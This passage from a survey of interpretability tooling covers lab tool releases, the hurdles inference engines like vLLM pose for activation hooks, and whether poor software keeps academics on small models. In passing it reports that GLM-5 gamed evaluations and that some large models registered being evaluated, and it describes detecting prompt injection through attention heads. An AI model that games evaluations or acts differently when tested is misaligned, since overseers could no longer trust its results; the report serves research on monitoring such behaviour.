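| NLAs | 7 May 2026 | Training code | NLAs for popular open models | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia | At least three months after Anthropic first used them |
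| HeadVis | 4 May 2026 | Reference version | None needed for basic use | 37 models on Neuronpedia | Five weeks from paper to Neuronpedia |
| Jacobian Lens | 6 July 2026 | Core methods | None, since the code calculates the lens from the model | A Neuronpedia demonstration on open-weight models | At least five weeks after outsiders first discussed the result |

Two of the 2026 tools became public at the same time as their papers, but Anthropic had the results earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe discussing the draft of the Jacobian Lens paper with Lindsey from the end of May. Anthropic has not said when it started work on any of the tools, so the delays may be longer.

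Trained parts matter most for NLAs, because few university groups could afford to train the two networks for a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can use the hosted NLAs through an API, which by default allows 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). That maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour is enough to study a conversation but slow for a large experiment. Neuronpedia grants higher limits on request.

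HeadVis came with the least support. Anthropic's *headvis* repository contains a single upload of the code, with a notice that the company does not maintain it or accept contributions. Most people will probably use the Neuronpedia version, which covers more than 36,000 heads (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Setting the agenda or allowing checks

Releases like these may give labs too much influence over what outsiders study. A student who picks a lab's method gets working code, trained parts and a website, most of which they would have to build themselves to pursue a new idea. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's front page featured nine releases, five from Anthropic or its fellows and two from Google DeepMind. Lin has said the aim of sharing circuit tracing is to bring others into a promising research direction, which is generous but also means that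 Anthropic chose the direction.

But public tools have let people find faults. The 2025 replication found the broken number structure and tested variants that Anthropic's papers had not. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team has since extended circuit tracing to cover attention, the biggest gap in the original method. Lin and Chanin have asked outsiders for NLA benchmarks that are hard to game, because NLAs sometimes produce details that were not in the text.

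Outsiders can sometimes check a result without the lab's code. The developer of *JLence* rebuilt the Jacobian Lens from its description and ran it on a laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. According to the project's page, there was no public code, although Anthropic's announcement links to some. A simple method and a clear paper were enough here, but they would not have been enough for NLAs or large CLTs, because training those costs far more than writing the software.

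The case for releasing the tools is therefore stronger than the case against, particularly since circuit tracing grew out of published work by university researchers. Withholding the tools would not have reduced Anthropic's influence much, because its papers would still have drawn attention to methods that outsiders could not test. Giving methods from outside the labs the same engineering help and hosting would be a better remedy for the imbalance.

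Outsiders can still run these checks only on open-weight models, so they cannot test whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally, but did not say, that it was being evaluated. Findings of that kind matter most for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

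## Tools for models of up to a trillion parameters

circuit-tracer works only with models that fit on one GPU, but the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have about a trillion parameters. Companies run models of this size on inference engines, and the two leading open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Researchers need the same speed to collect billions of activations or to watch a long chain of reasoning. Unfortunately, the techniques that make these engines fast also get in the way of hooks. Goodfire solved the problem privately for Kimi K2 Thinking, while the UK AI Security Institute, IBM and Neuronpedia have released public tools for vLLM.

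### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The engine stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the full text at every step.

Prefill is much faster per token than decode. A 1,000-token prompt gives the GPU 1,000 vectors to multiply by each weight matrix, which keeps its processors busy. In decode, each request supplies only one vector at a time, and reading the weights from memory takes longer than multiplying by them. Engines compensate by decoding many requests together, so that all of them share each read.

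SAE training needs only prefill, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Researchers can have the model write answers in advance, then feed the text back in and save the activations. Steering or monitoring an answer as the model writes it has to happen during decode.

### How fast engines get in the way of hooks

Suppose request A has a five-token prompt, request B has a three-token prompt, and the model is already partway through its answer to request C. With continuous batching, the engine forms a new batch for every forward pass from whatever work is waiting. It joins the tokens into one list:

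| | Rows 0–4 | Rows 5–7 | Row 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A | B | C |
| Phase | Prefill | Prefill | Decode |

An ordinary PyTorch model arranges activations by prompt, token and place in the vector. Here the hook receives nine vectors, with nothing to mark where one request ends and the next begins. The patching function in the John and Mary experiment selected token 10 with `resid[:, 10]`. On the engine's list, the same code would select the number at place 10 in every token's vector without raising an error.

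Engines also use chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that it doesn't hold up other requests. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, token 5,000 is at position 904 in the third chunk (both counting from zero). Code that saves activations must track the chunks to recover each token's position in the full prompt.

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this sum receives only a partial result. After the sum, every GPU has the same complete residual stream, so saving all the copies would waste space.

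CUDA graphs cause the most trouble during decode. Python normally launches each GPU operation separately, and when the operations are very short, launching them takes up much of the time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it without going back to Python. A hook written in Python runs while the engine makes the recording but not when the GPU replays it. Researchers therefore have to either turn the graphs off (eager mode) or write their intervention as GPU operations that become part of the recording. Changing the recording is slow. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that restarting vLLM took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and about a minute with a 32-billion-parameter model, and that recording the graphs took about 70% of that time.

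Attention patterns are a separate problem because most engines never store them. These engines use FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and discards each block's scores after using them. This saves a lot of memory on long texts, but it means hooks can't read the attention patterns.

Engines may also reuse the KV cache when two prompts begin with the same text. The model then skips the shared tokens in the second prompt, so a hook captures no activations for them. A steered request could leave altered values in the cache for a later request that should run normally. Blum and colleagues' system can't apply different interventions to requests that share cached text, which they list as an unsolved limitation.

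### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

To collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, Goodfire's engineers modified a copy of SGLang and avoided two of the obstacles. They collected activations only during prefill, where CUDA graphs matter less, so they left the graphs unsupported. They also read the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had summed their parts of the MLP's output, so they didn't have to reassemble slices.

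Moving the data off the GPU was harder. If the model had to wait for each transfer to finish, it would spend much of its time idle. Goodfire split the work into stages that run at their own pace:

1. The engine copies the batch's activations into a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory that it reserved in advance. The data stays on the GPU, so the copy is quick, and the model continues with the next layer.
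2. The engine adds a short record to a queue in the CPU's memory. The record gives the location of the copy, details of the tokens it came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to pinned memory. This is CPU memory that the operating system has to leave in place, so the GPU's hardware can send data to it directly while the model keeps running.
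4. Another thread splits the batch into its original texts, works out each token's position, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

For the nine-row batch above, the last thread would assign rows 0 to 4 to request A and rows 5 to 7 to request B. If A's text had been split into several chunks, the thread would label each piece so that later software could join them.

Goodfire reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines would process 3 billion tokens in about 21,400 seconds, or just under six hours, as the company says. Its figure for disk space is also plausible. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, which take up 14,336 bytes at 16-bit precision, so 3 billion tokens come to 43 TB. Goodfire stored them in about 33 TB, nearly a quarter less. The company also says the job would take more than a year at 100 tokens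 per second, but it would take slightly less, 347 days.

The harvest used about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost around $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Many university groups could afford that, but the engineering was harder than funding the compute. Collecting activations from only one layer also helped a great deal, because each machine then produced about 200 MB per second before compression, which fast disks can handle. All 61 layers would have produced about 12 GB per second on each machine and filled some 2,000 TB.

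Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The company has described how it collected the activations, but its description omits the steering code, and it has not announced a release of its modified SGLang. As with Garçon, outsiders can copy the design but can't run the software.

### vLLM-Lens: many experiments in one batch

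*vLLM-Lens* is a plugin that reads and steers the residual stream of models running in vLLM. Alan Cooney developed it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. AISI's team wanted to study behaviour that may appear only in very large models. The team cites work by Read and colleagues, who found that the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 was aware of being evaluated, but did not find the same in smaller models.

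Each request can carry its own instructions, such as which layers to save or which vector to add. vLLM already records the row where each request begins, because it has to send the right tokens back to the right user. For the nine-row batch, these boundaries are 0, 5, 8 and 9. The plugin's hook uses them roughly as follows:

```python
for i, request in enumerate(req_ids):
    rows = slice(query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1])
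    if request in steering:
        resid[rows] += steering[request]
    if request in to_save and gpu_rank == 0:
        saved[request].append(resid[rows].cpu())
```

If request B includes steering, the hook changes only rows 5 to 7. If request A includes saving its activations, the hook saves rows 0 to 4. Request C's answer continues as normal. Steering runs on every GPU that shares the layer, to keep their copies of the residual stream identical. Saving runs on only one of them, and the plugin then compresses the activations without loss and returns them with the model's answer.

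With the plugin, a researcher can question a model, steer it and run a lie-detection probe in the same batch. Previously, researchers often generated answers with vLLM and then loaded the model again in HuggingFace's code to examine its internals. The plugin also works with Inspect, AISI's software for evaluating models, so a probe's score can appear next to the ordinary test results.

To measure speed, AISI's team generated 1,000 answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta. Each tool had to save the activations of every token at one layer. vLLM-Lens took about 20% longer than plain vLLM, which saved nothing, and the other tools were much slower:

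| Software | Time compared with vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| HuggingFace Transformers | 8.1 times as long |
| nnsight 0.6.3, vLLM version | 10.6 times as long |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as long |

By contrast, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured nearly equal patching times for nnsight and TransformerLens with Llama 3.1 8B. Their test used a single batch of prompts, while AISI's had the models generate long sequences of tokens, which is where an inference engine saves the most time.

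AISI's team ran the test on Isambard, the British computing cluster where it had tuned the plugin, and acknowledges that this may have favoured its own tool. For the libraries without automatic batching, it started with 512 prompts at a time and halved the number until the job fitted in memory, so it made some effort to run them well.

The result for nnsight is probably out of date. Its vLLM version was slower than HuggingFace's ordinary code, which suggests a fault rather than a limit of the design. AISI's team attributed the slowness to problems that nnsight's developers were already fixing. In a provisional test of the corrected code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NDIF has since released newer versions of nnsight.

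A second test covered models that need several machines. AISI's team ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
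| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

For the three largest models, the team combined tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine some of the layers. The team has no nnsight comparison for these models because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory in multi-machine tests, even with small models. Based on these times, a researcher with 16 suitable GPUs can probe a trillion-parameter model in minutes, but the times don't measure how well the probes detected lies.

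vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. Researchers who need attention heads or MLP neurons have to edit the plugin's source code. AISI's team says coding agents can do this fairly easily because the plugin is small, and it is also working on an interface in the style of Garçon.

### What vLLM can save without a plugin

vLLM itself gained a way to save activations in version 0.18.0, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the developers wanted training data for draft models. A draft model is a small network that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once, and some draft models use the large model's activations as input.

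vLLM could already send activations to a draft model and move the contents of a KV cache to disk. The developers combined these two functions. They created a fake draft model that does no computation and simply puts the activations it receives into its own KV cache. Another component then copies that cache to a file. This lets vLLM manage the memory for activations in the same way as for ordinary requests.

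The feature is much narrower than a general hook. It reads the residual stream at chosen layers but can't change it, and it saves activations only for the prompt's tokens. It can use several GPUs in one machine but not several machines. Schmitt-Ulms expected the design to work with chunked prefill, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* tells users to switch chunked prefill off. The files are large. Four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for an 8,192-token prompt.

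Most of these limits don't matter for SAE training, because the researcher already has the text and needs only prefill. Goodfire had to modify an inference engine to collect activations at high speed, but a university group whose model fits on one machine can now do so without modifying one.

### IBM's vLLM-Hook

IBM started vLLM-Hook after David Cox, who leads its AI foundations research, asked colleagues whether their techniques worked on vLLM and found that many didn't. The plugin has a worker that saves or changes values while the model runs, and an analyzer that turns the saved values into a result. A configuration file lists the layers, attention heads or steering vectors to use, so other people can repeat the measurement on the same model. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight uses, including steering, detecting hallucinations and ranking documents.

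One use is detecting prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a text to make a model ignore its original task. During an attack, certain attention heads attend less to the original instruction. FlashAttention doesn't store these heads' attention patterns, so the worker saves the queries and keys, the vectors used to calculate attention scores. The analyzer then recomputes the patterns for the chosen heads. The example configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B keeps the extra work small by covering only 41 heads and the prompt's last token.

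*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that this check increased the running time by 1%, from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, while asking a language model to look for the attack increased it by 9%. In another demonstration, steering Microsoft's Phi-3-mini took about 2.7 seconds in vLLM and 25.1 seconds in HuggingFace's code. Steering added almost nothing to vLLM's normal running time.

Researchers at the University of Maryland got much worse results from an early version of vLLM-Hook. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* reports that even at one request per second, it took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Later tokens took five to eight times as long as normal. These results are compatible with IBM's because the Maryland team saved the residual stream at every layer, while IBM's demonstrations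 used a few heads or one steering vector. The early version also copied data while the model waited and prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs.

IBM addressed the second problem in version 1, released in November 2026. Its three standard workers, which save the residual stream, save queries and keys, and steer the model, now run inside the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead during decoding as small but give no figure. Researchers can still add ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

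IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's code page, also reports that the plugin and vLLM's built-in feature save numerically equivalent activations, and that the plugin leaves more GPU memory for the KV cache. If a researcher needs activations from only the last token, the plugin is faster, and its speed doesn't depend on prompt length.

### Tests by outside groups

The Maryland team and the group at the Technion in Israel behind *OrigaMI* each compared their own system with existing ones. Their results are independent evidence about nnsight and TransformerLens, but not about DMI-Lib and OrigaMI, which they built themselves:

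| Software | Tested by | Task | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Technion | Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 154% more time per token than plain vLLM |
| TransformerLens | Technion | The same | 443% |
| OrigaMI | Technion | The same | 1.2% |
| nnsight | Maryland | Saving seven values per layer in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | 54–71% over plain HuggingFace code |
| PyTorch hooks | Maryland | The same | 34–60% |
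| DMI-Lib | Maryland | The same | 0.4–6.8% |

Both groups confirm AISI's finding that the usual research libraries are much slower than an engine with built-in hooks, although how much slower depends heavily on the task and the baseline. Neither group tested vLLM-Lens or interp-engine. The Technion group's largest model had 123 billion parameters and the Maryland team's had 14 billion, so AISI's figures are still the main evidence for public tools at a trillion parameters.

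The Maryland paper also found that the PCIe connection, which carries activations from the GPU to the CPU, sets a limit that better software can't remove. For Llama 3 8B, the residual stream, layer outputs and MLP neurons together take up about 1.7 MB per token, so an engine that processes 20,000 tokens per second would produce 34 GB of activations every second. A PCIe 4.0 connection carries at most about 32 GB per second. Saving values at 325 points, including attention patterns, increased the running time by 575% to 726%, compared with 13% to 32% for a small set of hooks in the same test. When the connection can't keep up, DMI-Lib lets users choose between slowing the model down and losing some of the data. Reducing data before it leaves the GPU, as Garçon does, is therefore still useful on fast engines.

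Adding a hook can also change the model's output slightly. An engine often merges neighbouring operations, and a hook between them forces it to round and store the intermediate value. In the Maryland team's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, hooks on the residual stream and MLPs left the output identical, but hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision.

DMI-Lib saves far more kinds of data than vLLM's built-in feature. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that, on Qwen3-4B, DMI-Lib saves about 13 times as many numbers per token and also works during decode. But DMI-Lib's developers still call it a research preview. According to its code page, *DMI*, it supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, and steering is planned but not yet available.

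The Technion group found a way to read attention patterns without giving up FlashAttention's speed. Many methods need only the strong connections, so the group's version keeps the scores above a chosen threshold. FlashAttention goes through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running total. Suppose a token gives three earlier tokens unscaled scores of 3, 1 and 16, and the threshold is 10%:

| Earlier token | Unscaled score | Running total | Share so far | Final share |
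|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 100% | 15% |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 25% | 5% |
| Third | 16 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

The total can only grow, so a token's share can only fall, and the software can safely discard any token whose share so far is below 10%. In this example, it keeps all three tokens at first, then removes the second once the final total is known. The shares add up to 100%, so no more than ten tokens can pass the threshold, however long the text is. On 16,000-token prompts, the method increased the time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

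Running SAEs inside an engine adds more overhead. Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer increased the time per token by 3% to 9%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 14% to 43%, partly because SAEs take up memory. With Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs used 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which left less room for the KV cache, so the engine could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50. Their system can switch SAEs off and free the memory without a restart.

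### interp-engine

Neuronpedia released interp-engine on 31 August 2026. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that his team built it to run everything on the site, including steering, natural language autoencoders and circuit tracing. It uses vLLM by default but exposes far more of the model's internals than vLLM-Lens, with 34 hook points that have the same names in every supported architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. It also supports newer architectures that keep several residual streams in parallel.

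Lin reports that interp-engine processes more than 40 times as many tokens per second as HuggingFace's code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Running the Jacobian Lens on the same model was about seven times faster and gave the same results. The sevenfold gain is probably more relevant to researchers, since it includes the time for the analysis as well as for running the model. Both figures come from the developers, and HuggingFace's code is easy to outperform. A comparison with vLLM-Lens on the same task would better show how much the extra hook points reduce speed.

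The Neuronpedia team also compared its engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those from HuggingFace and other interpretability engines. It found and helped fix several wrong outputs in the other engines. Lin doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were, but the team has published its test scripts, so others can repeat the comparison. TransformerLens's developers caught errors in their own library the same way.

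The interp-engine website has a calculator to help researchers decide how many GPUs to rent. The user picks a model and the hook points, and the calculator suggests the smallest suitable GPU, estimates how many requests will fit, and writes the code to load the model. Neuronpedia expects to use the extra speed to host larger models and accept longer texts.

### Speed, flexibility and the missing experiments

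Fast tools are fast only for the operations their developers built into the engine. Anything else is slower or requires new code. Custom hooks in vLLM-Hook run without CUDA graphs. EasySteer, another vLLM plugin, handles simple steering at nearly full speed, but Blum and colleagues found that more complex interventions cut its throughput by up to 39%. nnsight and TransformerLens let researchers write almost any intervention in ordinary Python, so it makes sense to develop an experiment on a small model with one of these libraries and move it to an engine after deciding what to measure.

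Some familiar experiments already work on the fast tools. A researcher can do activation patching, for example, by steering with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

$$x_{\text{corrupted}} + \left(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupted}}\right) = x_{\text{clean}}$$

vLLM-Lens accepts a vector together with a layer and a token position, so it can patch the residual stream this way, apart from small rounding errors. All 180 patched runs of the John and Mary experiment could go to the engine as separate requests, and it would process many of them together.

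The most important feature that inference engines lack is support for gradients. A backward pass needs activations that these engines discard as soon as possible. Ko and Chen list backpropagation to internal values among the things that vLLM can't do by itself. nnsight can compute gradients when it runs a model in ordinary PyTorch, but it then loses the engine's speed. On a full search of a model's attention heads, a 40-fold gain in speed doesn't make up for the lack of gradients, because attribution patching, which uses gradients, saves far more computation than that.

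Most work on models split across GPUs has focused on reading and steering. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* covers models of up to 70 billion parameters with the logit lens, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The system does not compute gradients. Its 41-fold speed-up is over software that reran the model for every layer, so much of the gain comes from avoiding those reruns. The caption of the paper's table of speeds for different models still contains a drafting note about replacing dummy values, so those figures are best ignored.

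Attribution graphs need gradients and a transcoder for every layer. Lin lists circuit tracing as a use of interp-engine but gives no example on a very large model. Training the transcoders would also be a major project. For Kimi K2, the inputs and outputs of all the MLPs would take up about 1.7 MB per token, or 1,700 TB for a billion tokens. vLLM-Lens can't supply them because it reads the residual stream only between layers, and the change across a layer is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. interp-engine is more suitable because it has hook points inside the layers.

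Single-layer SAEs are much closer to being practical. An SAE with 131,072 features for Kimi K2 would have about 1.9 billion weights and need roughly 30 GB of memory during training, so it would fit on one large GPU. vLLM-Lens can read the activations, and SAELens can train on activations from any source. But researchers still have to write the software that connects the two, which must store or buffer tens of terabytes of activations, shuffle them and recover from crashes.

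## How far the tooling gap limits academic research

By late 2026, researchers with enough GPUs could read and steer a trillion-parameter model using free software. Yet many academic papers study models thousands of times smaller. Inadequate software may be one reason, but researchers may also lack GPUs, want to compare their results with earlier work, or have scientific reasons to choose a small model.

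### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who develop nnsight and NDIF, made the most detailed count of which models researchers study. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and removed those without experiments, those from before 2019, and those that used only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest open-weight model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

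Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, and only a few studied a model that scored 70% or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

More capable open models were available by then, so a shortage of them can't fully explain these choices. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, and researchers who have that much must still adapt their experiments to how the software splits the model. This is plausible, but the survey counted models and did not record why researchers chose them.

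The 40% threshold is also weak evidence for this kind of obstacle. Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, scored about 45%, and Mistral 7B, released that September, scored about 60%. Both fit on one large GPU, so researchers could pass the threshold without splitting a model across GPUs. Some researchers had probably chosen their models before either came out, since a paper takes months to write and publish.

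The size gap is more relevant to engineering, because it concerns models that need several GPUs. But the ratio rises whenever developers release larger models, even if researchers keep studying the same ones. The survey probably also understates how much research uses small models, because it leaves out papers that used only custom models, such as tiny transformers researchers train themselves.

No comparable count seems to exist for papers from 2025 or 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that researchers mainly use models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to validate SAE methods before scaling them up. For models above 10 billion parameters, it names only Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 as the main open sets of SAEs. Small models evidently remain common in SAE research, but the review doesn't give the share of papers that use them.

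### GPUs, closed weights and familiar tasks

A lack of GPUs rules out some experiments. Few university groups have sixteen 80 GB GPUs to spare for Llama 3.1 405B. But some researchers with good hardware choose very small models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tests methods for finding circuits on GPT-2 small. It uses Nvidia H100 GPUs, each of which could hold a model more than 100 times as large.

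The paper uses GPT-2 small because earlier researchers had already worked out circuits in it for tasks such as the John and Mary sentences, so a new method's results can be compared with theirs. Computing power also matters. The experiments use 30 random seeds and allow up to 30 minutes for each instance, and they would need far more computation with a large model.

A lack of software is easier to distinguish from a lack of GPUs at around 70 billion parameters. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* describes work on four 48 GB GPUs, which together had enough memory for the roughly 140 GB that Llama 3.1 70B takes. An existing program for the logit lens ran the 8-billion-parameter version on one GPU, but it couldn't use several GPUs and ran out of memory on larger models. The researchers had the weights and the hardware but had to write new software. Goodfire's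 harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking is a similar case, because the engineering was a bigger obstacle than the cost of GPU time.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the models in the papers with other models that anyone could download, so closed weights can't explain the gap they found. Closed weights are the reason outsiders don't study the internals of Claude or Gemini. IBM Think's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 best language models were open-weight, but only one of the 84 was in the top ten.

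Comparing results is partly a software problem. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that combines methods for finding, testing and using circuits. Many of these methods need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. These pairs exist for a few standard tasks, but a researcher with a spreadsheet of ordinary questions has to create them. Seth and colleagues argue that this work has largely confined circuit research to the standard tasks. CircuitKIT generates the pairs from templates.

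The habit is strong in their own library, which contains 13 methods for finding circuits. Six have been tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but the developers have validated the other seven only on GPT-2 with the John and Mary task.

### When a small model is the right choice

Researchers can find things in a small model that would be very hard to find in a large one. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Researchers understood this only after studying the network's internal workings.

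Size may also matter less than other properties of a model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly broke the behaviour. Circuits were more spread out and changed more with the input in models with standard multi-head attention, where each head has its own keys and values. The type of attention predicted these differences better than the number of parameters did. However, six models is a small sample, and models with different types of attention usually also differ in their training data.

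Some questions do require large models, such as why GLM-5 gamed evaluations when smaller models apparently did not.

Researchers at frontier labs also study small models, such as Anthropic's 18-layer research model and OpenAI's Python model, even though they usually have the GPUs, weights and software to study large ones. At least some small-model research is therefore a choice, although labs may also publish results on small models to keep details of their large ones private.

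### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test with data from published papers:

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Poor software | Groups move to larger models after adopting a new tool, without getting more GPUs | Model sizes before and after groups adopted vLLM-Lens, compared with similar groups that did not |
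| Too few GPUs | Groups use the largest model that their hardware can run | The hardware and models listed in each paper |
| Closed weights | Groups move up soon after a strong open-weight model comes out | Release dates and the dates when experiments began |
| Comparison with earlier work | Papers on standard tasks use smaller models than papers on new behaviours | The task and the stated reason for choosing the model |
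| Scientific choice | Lab researchers use small models about as often as academics do for the same question | Lab and university papers matched by topic |

NDIF's usage records would be of limited help in separating the effect of software from that of GPUs, because the service provides both. If its users moved to larger models, either could be the reason. A funder could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning applicants to receive either GPU time alone or the same GPU time plus an engineer.

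Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues released their data and code, so repeating their count for 2025 and 2026 should be fairly easy. Also recording each paper's hardware and reason for choosing a model would make the new count much more informative.

### What IBM's 12.23% means

In July 2026, IBM researchers Ko and Chen gave a talk on vLLM-Hook at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their slides cite an IBM survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026. A bar chart of "programmability" shows 12.23% for "vLLM-Eagle" and 100% for vLLM-Hook.

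"vLLM-Eagle" is the slides' name for vLLM's built-in way of saving activations. The slides don't define programmability, but it most likely means the share of surveyed papers whose methods would work with this feature alone. The 12.23% figure is consistent with that reading, since it could be, for example, 74 papers out of 605. If this reading is right, about one paper in eight needs only what vLLM already provides. Another slide shows that vLLM by itself can supply hidden states (here, the residual stream) but not attention patterns or the outputs of individual heads.

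Ko and colleagues' November 2026 technical report describes version 1 of the plugin but doesn't mention the survey. An earlier report dates from March, before the end of the period the survey covers. Outsiders can't check the figure without a list of the papers and a rule for scoring them.

The 100% score for vLLM-Hook is hard to accept as a result about interpretability in general, because a broad sample of papers would surely include some that use gradients, which the plugin's standard workers don't provide. Ko and Chen may have counted only papers whose methods vLLM-Hook could support, which would guarantee that score.

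The survey also can't show how much research inference engines prevented, because its 600 papers report finished experiments, presumably run with slower software such as HuggingFace's. If the 12.23% figure is accurate, it mainly shows how much work a company would have to do before using the published methods in a product that runs on vLLM.

### Where researchers' time goes

There seems to be no published record of how interpretability researchers spend their working hours. The closest thing to a user survey is Meyer's conversations with about a dozen TransformerLens users, many of whom had trouble adding models. Attempts to rerun finished research show in more detail what goes wrong.

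*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten code repositories by human researchers. Three of its authors checked whether the code ran, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether the findings held for new models or data. An AI agent built on Claude Code did the same checks separately.

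More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. The code often failed because of missing packages, trouble loading the model, or arrays with the wrong shape. In one agent's project, the shapes did not match when it tried to patch individual attention heads. Both the human repositories and the agents' work had these problems. The human checkers spent an average of 2.2 hours per project just evaluating research that someone else had already finished.

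The 90% figure comes from a strict test. The checking agent ran three times, and a project failed an item if it failed in any run, so one mistake by the agent could count against the project. But the human checkers found 87 failures themselves, almost three per project, so the problems were common.

Combining code from several papers takes more time. Seth and colleagues write that researchers usually publish each method in its own repository, with its own format for results. CircuitKIT's 13 methods for finding circuits feed into six tests and seven uses, such as pruning or editing a model. If every method had its own format, connecting each one to every test and use would require 169 converters. A shared format reduces this to 26 connections, one for each method, test and use.

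Incompatible code can also make published scores misleading. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with zeros, averages, or values from another prompt, then measure how much of the behaviour remains. Circuit A might preserve 80% of a behaviour and circuit B 60% when the replacements are zeros, but 70% and 85% when they are averages. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of replacement reversed the ranking of methods. Each repository has its own built-in choice, so researchers can't directly compare the scores in two papers.

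Inference engines add their own problems. *VERS* (2026) steers Qwen3-1.7B inside vLLM, which stores the residual stream as two separate arrays that the model adds together later. Reading only one array gives an incomplete activation, and replacing only one produces the wrong total, so the paper's hook edits the sum. The researchers also had to check that the changes reached the intended tokens.

An error that lets code run and produce a plausible plot can do more harm than a missing package. After HuggingFace changed what Llama and Qwen layers return, for example, existing code could still run but read the wrong part of an array. A researcher may spend weeks explaining a result produced this way.

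When a library changes, the people who maintain tools built on it have to update their code, which takes time and rarely leads to a paper. CircuitKIT, for example, still uses the 2.x series of TransformerLens, and its developers plan to support version 3 later.

### Who thinks tools are the bottleneck

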